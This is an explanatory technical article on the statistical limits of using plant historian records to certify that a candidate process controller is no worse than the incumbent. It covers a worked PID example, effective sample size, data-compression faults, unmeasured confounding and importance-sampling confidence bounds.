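# Why records from a controlled plant rarely prove that a new controller is no worse than the old one

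## The guarantee, the plant record and a worked example

Refineries, pulp mills and chemical works run under automatic controllers, which read instruments and adjust valves, heaters and pumps around the clock. The plant's computers store the readings in a database called a historian, which after some years holds a very large record of how the plant behaved under its existing controller. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing sequences of actions to collect reward, has statistical methods for using such records to judge a different controller before anyone switches it on. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) give gas turbine control as a case where learning often has to rely on recorded data alone, because experimenting on the machine could be unsafe.

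Suppose an engineer is considering replacing the controller now running (the incumbent) with a new one (the candidate). The engineer wants to use only an export from the historian to show, with 95% confidence, that the candidate is no worse than the incumbent.

### The control loop and its record

In a control loop, a controller moves something, such as a steam valve, to keep a measured quantity, such as the temperature of a tank, near a target called the setpoint. The controller reads the deviation from the setpoint and moves the valve, the valve changes the temperature, and the controller reads the deviation again. Engineers call this closed-loop operation.

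Proportional action moves the valve in proportion to the current deviation from the setpoint. During a lasting disturbance, such as a cold spell, the process settles a little away from the setpoint, because proportional action holds the valve off its normal position only while some deviation remains. Integral action adds up the deviation over time and keeps moving the valve until the deviation is gone. Adding a third term that responds to the rate of change gives the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes PID as dominant in regulatory control, the layer of automation that holds process variables at their setpoints.

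The historian stores time-stamped measurements, setpoints, controller outputs and modes (whether the loop was in automatic or an operator had it in manual). Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality Over Quantity*, warn that compression may have damaged the older stretches of a multi-year export, that a query may return interpolated values, and that a stored signal may be a filtered or clipped version of the raw measurement. These faults matter more than usual here because the methods require the action the incumbent took at each measurement, and an interpolated valve position may be one that the valve never held. Siang and colleagues also repeat an older description of process datasets as "data-rich but information-poor". Continuous plants run at steady state by design, so a long record may contain very little movement.

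### Policy, reward and return

In reinforcement learning the controller is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The state is the current information needed to predict what happens next. A PID controller is a deterministic policy, since it gives probability one to a single valve position in each state. With integral action, the state has to include the accumulated deviation as well as the present one. Each step earns a reward. Process engineers more often work with costs, such as setpoint error or energy use, and a reward is a cost with its sign reversed.

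The return is the total reward over a stretch of operation. A continuous plant has no natural last step, so the usual device is a discount factor γ, a number a little below one, which shrinks the weight of later rewards:

G = r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + …

A controller's performance, J, is the expected value of the return G. If every reward is at least R_min, every return is at least R_min/(1−γ). Scholl and colleagues note that no tighter lower bound is possible without knowing something about the system's structure.

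### What the guarantee means

A lower confidence bound is a number L, computed from the data, that satisfies

P( L ≤ J(candidate) ) ≥ 0.95.

The probability applies to the procedure, so if the engineer ran the same calculation on records from many identical plants, L would exceed the candidate's true performance in at most one plant in twenty. The engineer would then compare L with the incumbent's performance, which the record shows directly.

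Safe policy improvement puts the comparison inside the guarantee. A method of this kind takes the record and the incumbent and returns a new controller such that

P( J(new) ≥ J(incumbent) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ,

with δ = 0.05 for 95% confidence. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, call ζ the admissible performance loss. "No worse" in the strict sense means ζ = 0, and the literature seldom gets there. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that ζ is slack, so a method can honour the guarantee without improving anything. They add that "safe" in this usage concerns the return only. A controller with a better return could still push a vessel towards its pressure limit more often than the old one did, unless the reward penalises that heavily enough.

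A poorly framed comparison can also mislead. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, criticise the standard test, which compares a pessimistic estimate of the new controller with an optimistic estimate of the old one. Both controllers would run on the same plant, but the test can assume an unfavourable plant for the new one and a favourable plant for the old one. When the model is uncertain enough, the old controller fails the test even when compared with itself. They propose comparing both controllers on the same hypothetical plant and taking the worst difference across such plants, though they prove that calculating this exactly is NP-hard in general.

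The guarantee depends on two conditions. First, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, assume that the process generating the data stays the same, and say that the guarantees are only approximate where it does not. This limitation matters on a plant, because heat exchangers foul and catalysts age. Second, they show why the same data should not be used both to choose a controller and to certify it. An engineer who tests two candidates on the same data and accepts whichever passes may double the error rate, from 5% to 10%. Their algorithm avoids this by setting part of the data aside for a single test. The engineer in the worked example avoided it by fixing the candidate before opening the export.

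### Vacuous bounds

A valid bound is easy to get, because the engineer could write down R_min/(1−γ) without any measurements and the candidate's performance would certainly be at or above it. A bound is vacuous when it is valid but no better than what one knew without data. The term is common in learning theory. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) illustrates it with a guarantee that an image classifier will err with probability below 500%. Controllers have three kinds of vacuous bound, which look quite different when written out.

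A lower confidence bound can lie below the lowest possible return. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) used 100,000 simulated runs of a standard test problem, an underpowered car on a hill, with returns rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Two textbook inequalities gave 95% lower bounds of −5,831,000 and −129,703, which are correct but uninformative. The paper's own inequality, designed for the purpose, gave 0.154 from the same runs, so the problem was how the textbook inequalities used the data.

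In safe policy improvement, the permitted loss ζ can exceed the whole range of returns. The guarantee already excludes nothing once ζ reaches J(incumbent) − G_min, where G_min is the lowest possible return, because the new controller may then be as bad as any controller can be. Scholl and colleagues use a benchmark in which a boat drifts near a waterfall, with 25 positions and 5 actions, returns between 0 and 80, and an incumbent that scores about 30. They quote the loss formula for baseline bootstrapping, a method that departs from the incumbent only where the record holds enough visits. With 10,000 visits to every pairing of position and action, and 95% confidence, the formula gives a ζ of about 115. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) reports that an earlier guarantee would have had a margin of error of 2 on the transition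 probabilities in all the paper's experiments. That is the greatest possible distance between two probability distributions on the measure the guarantee uses, so it would have had to allow for every conceivable system.

A method can also be safe only because it returns the incumbent controller. Scholl and colleagues found that bringing the permitted loss on the waterfall benchmark down to 8 would take roughly two million visits to each pairing. With fewer visits, the output "would always be the behavior policy", meaning the incumbent, and they left the method out of that experiment. The guarantee still holds, because the incumbent is no worse than itself. But an engineer could read the certificate (95% confidence, no worse than before) and miss that it describes the controller already running. The policy-improvement algorithm of Thomas and colleagues avoids this confusion by returning "No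 Solution Found" when its test fails.

### The worked example

Let y be the deviation of a temperature from its setpoint and u the displacement of a valve from its normal position. The plant follows

y(t+1) = 0.95 y(t) + 0.1 u(t) + e(t),

where e is an independent, normally distributed disturbance with mean zero and variance 1. One step takes six minutes. With the valve left alone, a deviation shrinks by 5% a step, so the time constant, the time a first-order process needs to complete about 63% of its response, is about two hours. A year holds 87,600 steps.

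The incumbent is u = −0.5y. Substituting it into the plant equation gives a closed-loop coefficient of 0.95 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.90, so nine tenths of any deviation remains at the next step. The candidate, u = −2y, has four times the gain, and its coefficient is 0.95 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.75. In steady operation the variance v of the deviation is constant, so for a closed-loop coefficient c, v = c²v + 1, or v = 1/(1 − c²). The variance is therefore 1/0.19 = 5.26 for the incumbent and 1/0.4375 = 2.29 for the candidate.

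The natural reward is −y², whose long-run average is minus the variance. But a normal disturbance can be of any size, so this reward has no lower limit, and the bounds the engineer wants require one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that a lower limit on the return is needed to shift and rescale negative rewards before applying a bound based on importance weights (ratios of the two controllers' action probabilities). The reward therefore counts any deviation beyond 10 as exactly 10, which makes the lowest reward −100. Under the incumbent, a deviation of 10 is more than four standard deviations and occurs about once a year, so the clipping has no visible effect on the averages.

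| | Incumbent, u = −0.5y | Candidate, u = −2y |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop coefficient | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Variance of y | 5.26 | 2.29 |
| Average reward per step | −5.26 | −2.29 |
| Expected discounted return, γ = 0.99 | −526 | −235 |
| Standard deviation of u | 1.15 | 3.02 |

The discounted returns start at handover, when the candidate takes over with whatever deviation the incumbent has left. Neither controller's return can be lower than −100/(1 − 0.99) = −10,000.

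The candidate is much better on this reward, cutting the variance by more than half. But it also moves the valve much more, as the last row shows. If the engineer penalized valve movement by subtracting λu² from the reward, the incumbent would be better once λ passed about 0.38.

The wide margin is small on the scale that a bound has to work with. A lower bound of −100 on the candidate's average reward is vacuous, and a bound of −50, though not vacuous, is too weak to justify changing a controller. The engineer needs a lower bound above −5.26 when the true average is −2.29, so the bound can be off by only about 3 on a range of 100. In the other form of the guarantee, any permitted loss above 94.74 per step excludes nothing.

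All of these figures depend on the values 0.95 and 0.1, and the engineer knows neither. If both were known, the engineer could compare the controllers with two lines of arithmetic and wouldn't need the plant record. The problem of identifiability is whether a record made under feedback can supply these values, and that depends on the kind of data in the record as well as the amount.

A more immediate obstacle is that the incumbent always makes the same move at the same deviation, so the record never shows the candidate's move, except when y is zero and both leave the valve alone. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) notes that the usual measure of how badly data cover a new policy's actions can be infinite if the policy that collected them lacks randomisation. The example therefore has a variant with dither, a small known random signal added to the controller output.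 The incumbent becomes u = −0.5y + d and the candidate u = −2y + d, where d is normal with standard deviation 0.5 and drawn afresh at each step. The dither adds 0.1² × 0.25 = 0.0025 to the disturbance variance, which raises the incumbent's output variance from 5.26 to 5.28 and leaves the candidate's at 2.29. The temperature varies only slightly more, but the valve now moves constantly. A historian will contain dither only if somebody decided to inject it before the recording began.

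The example has one proportional gain, no integral action and no delay, so that a reader can check every figure by hand. It is also easier for the statistical methods to handle than a real unit would be, because it has a single state variable, measured perfectly. A distillation column may have hundreds of state variables, according to Bloor and colleagues.

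## Counting the independent evidence in the record

One year of the worked example has 87,600 rows, one every six minutes. The usual formulas for the accuracy of an average assume independent observations, but these rows are far from independent. Under the old controller, nine tenths of any deviation remains in the next row, so each row largely repeats the one before it.

### Effective sample size

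The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones at hand. For an average, it follows from the variance of a sum. If each of n readings has variance v, the variance of their sum contains n variances and, for each gap of k steps, 2(n − k) covariances. In a first-order series like this one, readings k steps apart have correlation r^k, where r = 0.90 is the closed-loop coefficient. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

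(v/n) × [ 1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) r^k ], summed over k from 1 to n − 1.

When the record is much longer than the time over which readings stay correlated, 1 − k/n is close to one for every term that matters. The powers of r then add up to r/(1 − r), and the bracket becomes (1 + r)/(1 − r). Independent readings would have given v/n, so

n_eff = n (1 − r)/(1 + r).

*Effective Number of Observations and Unbiased Estimators of Variance for Autocorrelated Data* (Zięba, 2010) gives this derivation and traces the idea back to at least 1935. With r = 0.90, the effective number of readings is the row count divided by 19. The year's records therefore tell us as much about the average temperature as about 4,600 independent readings would, or one every 1.9 hours.

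The reward depends on the squared deviation, which loses its correlation faster than the readings do. For normally distributed readings, the correlation between two squared deviations is the square of the correlation between the readings, which *Fundamental Limits of Stability Inference in High-Dimensional Complex Systems* (2026) derives for first-order series. Replacing 0.90 with 0.81 gives a factor of 9.53 and about 9,200 independent readings. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) gives the same factor for products of two weather series that each have r = 0.9, so forty years of monthly data, or 480 observations, are equivalent to about 50 independent ones.

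When a loop swings back and forth around its setpoint, an overshoot and the undershoot after it cancel in the average. Zięba notes that such negative correlations can push the count of independent readings for the average above n. The squared deviation doesn't benefit, because squaring removes the sign.

### What a year of rows buys

For normal data, the estimated variance has a relative standard error of √(2/n_eff), where n_eff is the effective number of independent readings. Here n_eff is 9,200, so the error is 1.5%. Treating every row as independent would wrongly give 0.5%. The incumbent's average reward is therefore estimated at −5.26, give or take 0.08. The candidate's true advantage is about 3, so uncertainty about the incumbent hardly affects the comparison.

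The record provides no evidence about the candidate controller yet because it contains none of the moves that controller would make. A century of the same operation would narrow the 1.5% uncertainty to 0.15%, but would still provide no evidence about the candidate.

Faster logging doesn't help either. Taking readings more often over the same period adds rows, but it also moves r towards one. Zięba shows that n_eff then approaches T/(2T₀), where T is the length of the record and T₀ is the time over which the correlation falls to about 37%. In the example, T₀ is 57 minutes and the limit is 4,615. Logging every second would increase the number of rows from 87,600 to 31.5 million but add only about four independent readings.

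Slow disturbances add much more uncertainty to the yearly average than fast ones. Suppose changes in feed quality add a component to the temperature with a variance of 0.5, about a tenth of the incumbent's variance, and a correlation time of ten days. This component would be hard to see on a trend plot, but it would contribute 24 times as much as the fast component to the variance of the yearly average, because a year contains far fewer independent values of it.

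| One year of the example | Rows | Independent readings, average | Independent readings, squared deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged every six minutes | 87,600 | 4,600 | 9,200 |
| Logged every second | 31.5 million | 4,600 | 9,200 |
| Logged every hour | 8,760 | 4,200 | 6,900 |
| Every six minutes, with the ten-day disturbance | 87,600 | 200 | 3,000 |

Integral action would remove most of the slow component from the temperature, but that component would then appear in the valve position. The engineer also has to estimate these correlations from the same record. The slowest component affects the count most, but its correlation estimate is the least certain because a year holds only about 36 of its correlation times.

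Some changes are too slow for the formula. A year of records contains one winter, and may contain only two cleanings of a heat exchanger and half the life of a catalyst charge. Recording more rows within that year does not add more of these events. Zięba's formulas require a mean, a variance and correlations that do not depend on the length of the record, and he names the random walk as a process that does not meet this requirement. For such series he points to the Allan variance, which measures how much the averages of neighbouring stretches differ.

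### Independent trajectories and a stationary plant

The bounds of Thomas and colleagues use one random variable for each trajectory (a recorded run from start to end), and these variables must be independent and have the same expected value. A simulation can return its car to the bottom of the hill after every run, so each run is a separate trajectory. A continuous plant never restarts, so the engineer has to cut its record into pieces to serve as trajectories.

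With γ = 0.99, the weight on a reward falls to 1% after 458 steps, just under two days. Cutting the record into pieces of that length gives 191 trajectories a year. The rewards beyond each cut could still lower the return by as much as 100, and a valid lower bound has to allow for that, which is a large allowance when the two controllers' returns differ by only 291. In the plain example, the trajectories are close to independent because the correlation between readings a day apart is negligible. With the ten-day disturbance, the slow components at the start of neighbouring trajectories have a correlation of 0.83, so a bound that treats all 191 as independent would overstate the confidence.

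The engineer can check whether the plant is stationary by comparing the variance from month to month. In the example, a month of data holds about 770 independent readings of the squared deviation, so each monthly variance should have a standard error of about 5%. If the monthly variances scatter much more widely than that, the plant or its disturbances have changed.

But the test is weak, because feedback hides changes in the plant. If fouling cut the valve's effect from 0.10 to 0.08, the incumbent's variance would rise from 5.26 to 5.82. This 11% rise is about two standard errors of a monthly figure, so one month of data could easily fail to show that the valve had lost a fifth of its effect. The candidate's variance would rise by 16%, because it relies more on the valve. Passing the test also doesn't show that next year will resemble this one.

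### Faults in the export

All these counts assume that the rows hold what the instruments measured. Many data historians save space with the swinging-door algorithm, which stores a reading and then no more while a straight line fits the later readings within a set tolerance. When someone queries the missing readings, the historian interpolates them along the line.

Thornhill, Shoukat Choudhury and Shah (2004), in *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*, measured the effects of compression on three uncompressed flow records from BP, each covering nearly three hours at ten-second intervals. They compressed each record by increasing factors, rebuilt it and repeated the standard analyses. The variance fell and the mean shifted slightly. Two records that had tested as linear tested as nonlinear once the compression factor reached four. The Harris index, which compares a loop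 with the best achievable control, made the loops look worse than they were, because the straight lines in the rebuilt records are easier to predict than the noise they replaced. The discarded part of the signal was also correlated with the part that remained, so an analyst can't treat the loss as independent noise.

One rule of thumb is to use archived data with caution up to a compression factor of three. In an industrial export of 21 signals from Celanese Canada, only five were within that limit, and the highest factor was 93.8.

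An engineer can estimate the compression factor of any export with the check from Thornhill and colleagues. Readings that the historian interpolated lie on a straight line between stored ones, so each is the average of its two neighbours, to within rounding. The engineer counts the rows where this holds. If it holds for 90 rows in 100, the historian stored about ten of them and the compression factor is about ten. The export has to use the original sampling interval, because a longer interval makes the factor look smaller. In an example from Thornhill and colleagues, ten-second data with a true factor of 24 appears to have a factor of 4 when exported at one-minute intervals.

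More recently, Faqehi, Alhuraib and colleagues at Saudi Aramco (2025) applied the swinging-door algorithm to simulated signals. *The Impact of Data Compression in Real-Time and Historical Data Acquisition Systems* reports a standard deviation 8% too low and a mean off by 2.1%, but does not tie either figure to one setting. The error in the standard deviation makes the variance 15% too low. In the worked example, that would cause an error of 0.8 in the incumbent's reward, which is ten times the statistical error, and more data would not reduce it.

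Faqehi and colleagues also fitted prediction models to a temperature signal that compression had reduced from 1,000 points to 32. The average error of a linear regression fell from 0.20 to 0.04, while the error of an autoregressive moving-average model, a standard tool for time series, rose from 0.23 to 0.70. They suggest that compression may have removed noise and made the underlying relationships clearer. A simpler explanation is that the regression had been fitted to continue straight lines.

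Compression can do less harm when somebody tunes it. *Statistical evaluation data exception and compression algorithm applied industrial data* reports an 80% reduction in volume with an accumulated error of 0.000638%, though a small accumulated error doesn't by itself show that the variance was preserved. But often nobody tunes it. Control Global's *When real time data that isnt real* describes plants that keep ten-second sampling and a 1% compression deviation out of habit. On an instrument with a 100-degree span, that deviation is one degree, which is 44% of the incumbent's standard deviation in the example, and Faqehi and colleagues class 25% as aggressive.

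For this engineer, the worst effect of compression is that it distorts the relation between measurement and move. The incumbent follows u = −0.5y exactly, so u + 0.5y should be zero in every row. If the historian compresses the two signals separately, the straight lines in one won't match those in the other, and u + 0.5y will scatter around zero. An analyst could mistake that scatter for dither and conclude that the incumbent had made a range of moves at each deviation.

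Missing controller internals also make moves look random when they aren't. If the historian lacks a PID controller's accumulated deviation, or the filtered measurement it acts on, identical rows will show different moves. Siang and colleagues warn about clocks that disagree between two vendors' systems, which have a similar effect because each move is paired with the wrong measurement.

Hourly logging keeps most of the independent readings needed to estimate the old controller's average, as the table shows, but it omits nine of every ten control actions because the controller acts more often than the plant logs. That makes the record unsuitable for any method that multiplies the probabilities of successive actions, since such a method needs every action.

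The recorded controller output may also differ from what the valve did. One of the BP records came from a loop with a sticking valve, and a valve at the end of its travel can't move any further, whatever the controller output. If the valve in the example could move only 3 units either way, the incumbent would hit the limit less than 1% of the time. The candidate's output would exceed the limit about a third of the time, so the record would contain very little data from conditions in which the candidate would often run.

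The engineer next has to mark the periods when the incumbent controller was actually running. Siang and colleagues recommend querying the loop's mode tag and checking whether individual variables were out of service while the wider control system was on. Retuning also matters, because if somebody changed the gain in June, that year's record holds data from two controllers. Thomas and colleagues' method accepts data from several controllers, provided that each trajectory is labeled with the controller that produced it.

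Even routine data cleaning can bias the result. Siang and colleagues caution that a filter meant to remove shutdowns by dropping all values below a threshold also removes upsets. Those are the old controller's worst hours, so removing them makes its average reward look better than it was.

### Causes that nobody recorded

An export can pass all these checks and still mislead if people made some of the moves for reasons that the historian doesn't record. Box (1966), in *Use and Abuse of Regression*, describes a chemical process in which operators raise the pressure whenever the vessel starts to froth. An unmeasured impurity causes the frothing and also lowers the yield. The records therefore show low yield at high pressure, although pressure has no effect on yield. Box points out that the fitted relation still predicts the yield while the operators carry on as before. It fails once the pressure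 changes for other reasons, as it would under a new controller.

Methods for judging a new controller from old data assume no unmeasured confounding. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) states this condition as a requirement that the action may depend only on the recorded context and on randomness independent of everything else.

Even a small violation spoils the worked example. Suppose an operator can see part of the coming disturbance, f, perhaps by watching which feed tank is in use, and f accounts for 0.25% of the disturbance variance. The operator adds −10f to the valve position, which cancels f exactly because the valve's effect is 0.1. These extra moves have a standard deviation of 0.5, the same as the dither in the example's variant. The next deviation is then 0.90y plus the rest of the disturbance, whatever the valve position.

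An estimator that treats the extra moves as random will estimate that the valve has no effect. It will put the candidate's average reward at about −5.25, the same as the incumbent's, when the true figure is −2.29. More data will reduce the variance of this estimate but won't correct the error.

The error can also go the other way. If the operator's moves rose and fell with the hidden disturbance, perhaps because both resulted from changes in production rate, an extra move of +10f would make the valve look twice as strong as it is. The estimate for the candidate would then be about −1.6, which is better than its true performance, and with enough data a 95% lower bound would almost always be above the true value.

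Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) explain in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that changing the estimator doesn't help when a cause is missing from the data, because neither a fitted model of outcomes nor importance weights can correct for it. They replace the single estimate with a worst-case range, based on an assumed limit to how much the hidden cause influences each decision. The range stays informative when the hidden cause affects one decision in a sequence, as when a doctor decides whether to give antibiotics and then follows a protocol. When it can affect every decision, the possible bias grows exponentially with their number, and a two-day trajectory in the example has 458 decisions. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) finds that existing diagnostics miss the problem, and that nobody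 can calculate the bias from the log because it depends on the true action probabilities.

Plants have one advantage over hospitals here. A controller in automatic computes its move from a known formula, so if the historian records every input to that formula, no hidden cause can affect the move. The engineer could therefore keep only the rows recorded in automatic, but operators tend to take over when something is going wrong, so this selection leaves out some of the worst conditions. Operators also change setpoints while the loop stays in automatic, often for reasons recorded only in the shift log, if at all. The selection also discards the operators' manual moves, which were the only variation around the formula, although the engineer cannot treat them as random.

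## Trying importance-sampling bounds

Suppose the engineer's export passes all of those checks and no hidden cause moved the valve. The most direct way to judge the candidate is then to reweight the record, giving more weight to days on which the incumbent happened to move the valve as the candidate would have, and less to the others. Thomas and colleagues turned this idea into a lower confidence bound, in a method they call high-confidence off-policy evaluation. "Off-policy" means that the data come from a different controller than the one under test.

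### The procedure

The method treats each trajectory as one observation. In the worked example, a trajectory is now one day, or 240 steps, and its return is the day's average reward without discounting. A year then gives 365 trajectories, each half as long as the two-day trajectories needed with discounting, which makes the problem easier for the method.

1. The engineer rescales every return to lie between 0 and 1. Here R = (average reward + 100)/100, so the incumbent scores 0.947 and the candidate, if anyone could run it, would score 0.977.

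2. The engineer computes each trajectory's importance weight, which is the product of one ratio per step, and multiplies the return by it:

   w = [π_new(u₁|y₁)/π_old(u₁|y₁)] × … × [π_new(u_T|y_T)/π_old(u_T|y_T)], X = wR.

Here π_new(u|y) is the probability that the new controller makes move u at deviation y, or the probability density if the valve position is continuous, and π_old(u|y) is the same for the old controller.

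3. The engineer replaces every weighted return above a cap c by c itself, so Y = min(X, c). Cutting off large values can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. The cap must not depend on the data that produce the bound, so the method sets aside a twentieth of the trajectories to choose it.

4. The engineer applies a concentration inequality, which limits how far the average of independent values is likely to lie from its expected value, to the other n trajectories:

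   L = Ȳ − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n−1)) − √(2V ln(2/δ)/n).

5. The engineer accepts the candidate only if L exceeds the incumbent's score.

The weights in step 2 work because the probability of a whole trajectory is a product of the controller's probabilities and the plant's. The plant's probabilities are the same under both controllers, so they cancel in the ratio. The expected value of the average of X is therefore the candidate's performance, and computing the average doesn't require a model of the plant.

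In the formula, Ȳ is the average of the capped weighted returns, V is their sample variance, and δ is 0.05, so ln(2/δ) is 3.69. The second term accounts for large values that the sample may have missed, so it grows with the cap and shrinks as 1/n. The third term accounts for ordinary sampling error and shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n.

Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the trajectories to search for a candidate when the algorithm also has to find one. The engineer already has a candidate and needs only the small split for the cap, which leaves 347 days.

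With 347 days, the second term is 0.025 times the cap. In the best case, the candidate itself would have been running all year. Every weight would then be one, a cap of 1 would not reduce any of them, and the bound would be 0.977 − 0.025 − 0.001 = 0.951. That is only slightly above the incumbent's 0.947, and a cap of 1.2 would eliminate the difference. A year of daily trajectories is therefore enough only if the weights stay very close to one.

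### Where the method works

In the car-on-a-hill test, each of the 100,000 runs lasted only 20 steps, and the ratio at any one step could not exceed about 3. Multiplied over 20 steps, these ratios could still produce a weighted return as large as about 10^9.4. The largest weighted return observed was 316, and the average was 0.191.

| Inequality | How large values enter | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
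| Hoeffding | largest possible value, divided by √n | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | largest possible value, divided by n | −129,703 |
| Anderson | largest observed value | 0.055 |
| Thomas and colleagues | cap, divided by n | 0.154 |

The best cap was around 100. Anderson's inequality also avoids depending on the largest possible value, but it requires all trajectories to come from the same distribution, so an engineer couldn't use it on a record that spans a retuning.

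Thomas and colleagues also tested the method on a marketing problem, using a simulator fitted to data from a large company's website. The policy chose between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times per visitor. The old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086. With two million trajectories, the 95% lower bound reached 0.077, just enough to show an improvement. The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it could collect two million trajectories in days. A 20-step trajectory on the plant takes two hours, so two million would take more than 450 years.

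The companion paper offers two less strict replacements for the inequality. Student's t-test assumes that the average weighted return is normally distributed, and the bootstrap estimates the spread of the average by resampling the observed returns. Thomas and colleagues call the resulting algorithms "semi-safe" because each relies on an assumption that is usually false though often reasonable. They compared the methods on artificial data with a long upper tail, allowing an error rate of 5%. The capped bound made no errors in 100,000 trials, so it is much looser than a 5% error rate requires, while the bootstrap's error rate stayed close to 5%. But the plant's record for the year lacks the large weights, and resampling can't produce them.

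### A deterministic incumbent

Without dither, the incumbent's support (the set of actions it takes with non-zero probability) is a single valve position at each deviation, and the candidate chooses a different one. Every recorded move therefore has probability zero under the candidate, so each day's weight, Ȳ and V are all zero. With a cap of 1, the formula gives L = −0.025, which corresponds to an average reward of −102.5. This bound is valid but uninformative, because the average reward can't be lower than −100. A longer record would only raise the bound towards −100.

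The error is on the safe side because the rescaling in step 1 makes returns non-negative. The candidate's performance is the sum, over all the trajectories it could produce, of each one's probability times its return. Trajectories that the incumbent can't produce never enter the record, so the estimate omits them, and omitting non-negative terms can only lower the total.

Skipping the rescaling would cause the opposite error. The plant's raw rewards are never positive, so zero is a perfect score. The same zero weights would then produce an estimate of zero for the candidate, as if it had held the temperature exactly at its setpoint all year.

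Partial overlap doesn't help much. Suppose the candidate copied the incumbent up to a deviation of 8 and acted more strongly beyond that. Under the incumbent, the deviation exceeds 8 on roughly 6% of days. Those days get a weight of zero and the rest a weight of one, so the estimate falls to about 0.89, below the incumbent's 0.947, however good the new action is. *Breaking Determinism* (Yeom, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) derives this ceiling for advertising auctions, where the highest-scoring advertisement always wins. When both policies are deterministic and rewards are non-negative, the estimate for the new policy can't exceed the old policy's score. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the exact shortfall for a single decision is the expected reward of the new policy's choices that the old policy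 never makes.

### An incumbent with dither

Dither removes the zero probabilities, so each controller can in principle make any move the other makes. The importance weights are then correct on average, but they vary enormously.

Let Δ be the difference between the moves the two controllers intend at a given deviation, s the standard deviation of the dither, and x the dither actually drawn. Dividing one normal density by the other gives the ratio for one step:

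ρ = exp( Δx/s² − Δ²/(2s²) ).

Its average is one. Its square is exp(2Δx/s² − Δ²/s²), and the average of exp(2Δx/s²) over a normal x is exp(2Δ²/s²), so the mean squared ratio is exp(Δ²/s²). If Δ is constant, the fresh dither makes the steps independent and their mean squares multiply. Over T steps,

mean of w² = exp( TΔ²/s² ).

If a candidate differs from the incumbent only by holding the valve 0.1 higher at all times, and s = 0.5, then Δ/s is 0.2. The mean squared weight for a day is then exp(240 × 0.04), or about 15,000. The weights average one, so their standard deviation is about 120. Averaging over 365 days leaves a standard error of about 6 in a score that must lie between 0 and 1.

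In most years the estimate is far too low. The median weight is 0.008, and half of the expected average comes from days with a weight above about 120. Only about one day in a thousand has a weight that large, so seven years in ten contain no such day.

*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2020) proves that this happens generally. Under mild conditions, a trajectory's weight shrinks to zero like exp(−cT) with probability one as the number of steps T grows, although its average stays at one. The rate c is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two controllers' moves, which measures how easily the recorded moves reveal which controller made them. If the one-step ratios are bounded, the variance of the weighted return grows at least exponentially with T.

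The value of c is 0.02 for the shifted valve and 23.7 for the real candidate, which has a gain of 2. With c at 23.7, a typical day gets a weight of about 10^−2,475. Double-precision arithmetic rounds numbers below about 10^−324 to zero, so the engineer's software would usually output the same column of zeros as it did without dither.

The formula also shows which candidates the engineer could assess from the record. Suppose the engineer wants a mean squared weight below 10, so that 365 days carry about as much information as 36 unweighted ones. Then TΔ²/s² must stay below ln 10, or 2.30. For a day, Δ/s must therefore be less than 0.098 and Δ less than 0.049. The difference in moves is the change in gain times the deviation, and a typical deviation is 2.3, so the gain can change by at most about 0.02.

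The engineer could therefore compare a gain of 0.50 with 0.52, but the candidate has a gain of 2. Changing the gain to 0.52 would improve the average reward by about 0.1, hardly more than the 0.08 uncertainty in the incumbent's average. The bound couldn't certify that improvement anyway, because it is 0.001 on the rescaled returns and the second term of the formula lowers the bound by at least 0.025.

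Even this calculation is too favorable to the method, because it treats the difference in moves as constant. The difference grows with the deviation, and the few large deviations dominate the average squared weight. For a linear plant, this average can be calculated exactly. It becomes infinite over a day once the gain rises by more than about 0.04, and over a single step at a change of 0.15, a tenth of the change the engineer wants.

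A larger dither helps less than one might expect, even apart from the cost of running it. It makes a given difference between the two controllers' moves smaller relative to the dither, but it also disturbs the temperature, and larger temperature deviations widen that difference. For this candidate, no amount of dither would bring a day's mean squared weight below about 10,000.

### Remedies for long trajectories

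Researchers have proposed many ways to handle problems with the importance weights. Some address the number of steps and others address actions missing from the record, so the engineer has to check which problem each method solves.

| Remedy | Long trajectories | Missing actions | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-decision weights | Partly | No | Discounting outruns the growth of the weights |
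| Self-normalised weights | No | No | Many trajectories with substantial weight |
| Doubly robust estimation | Partly | Only through its model | An accurate model and little process noise |
| Options | Yes | No | Both controllers use the same lower-level controllers |
| Dropping steps or states | Partly | No | The dropped decisions hardly affect the return |
| Stationary density ratios | Yes | No | Bounded ratios, estimated accurately |
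| Comparison at switching points | No, one decision | Near the switching point | Constant differences in reward |
| Randomness in the surroundings | No, one decision | Yes | A known or estimable source of randomness |

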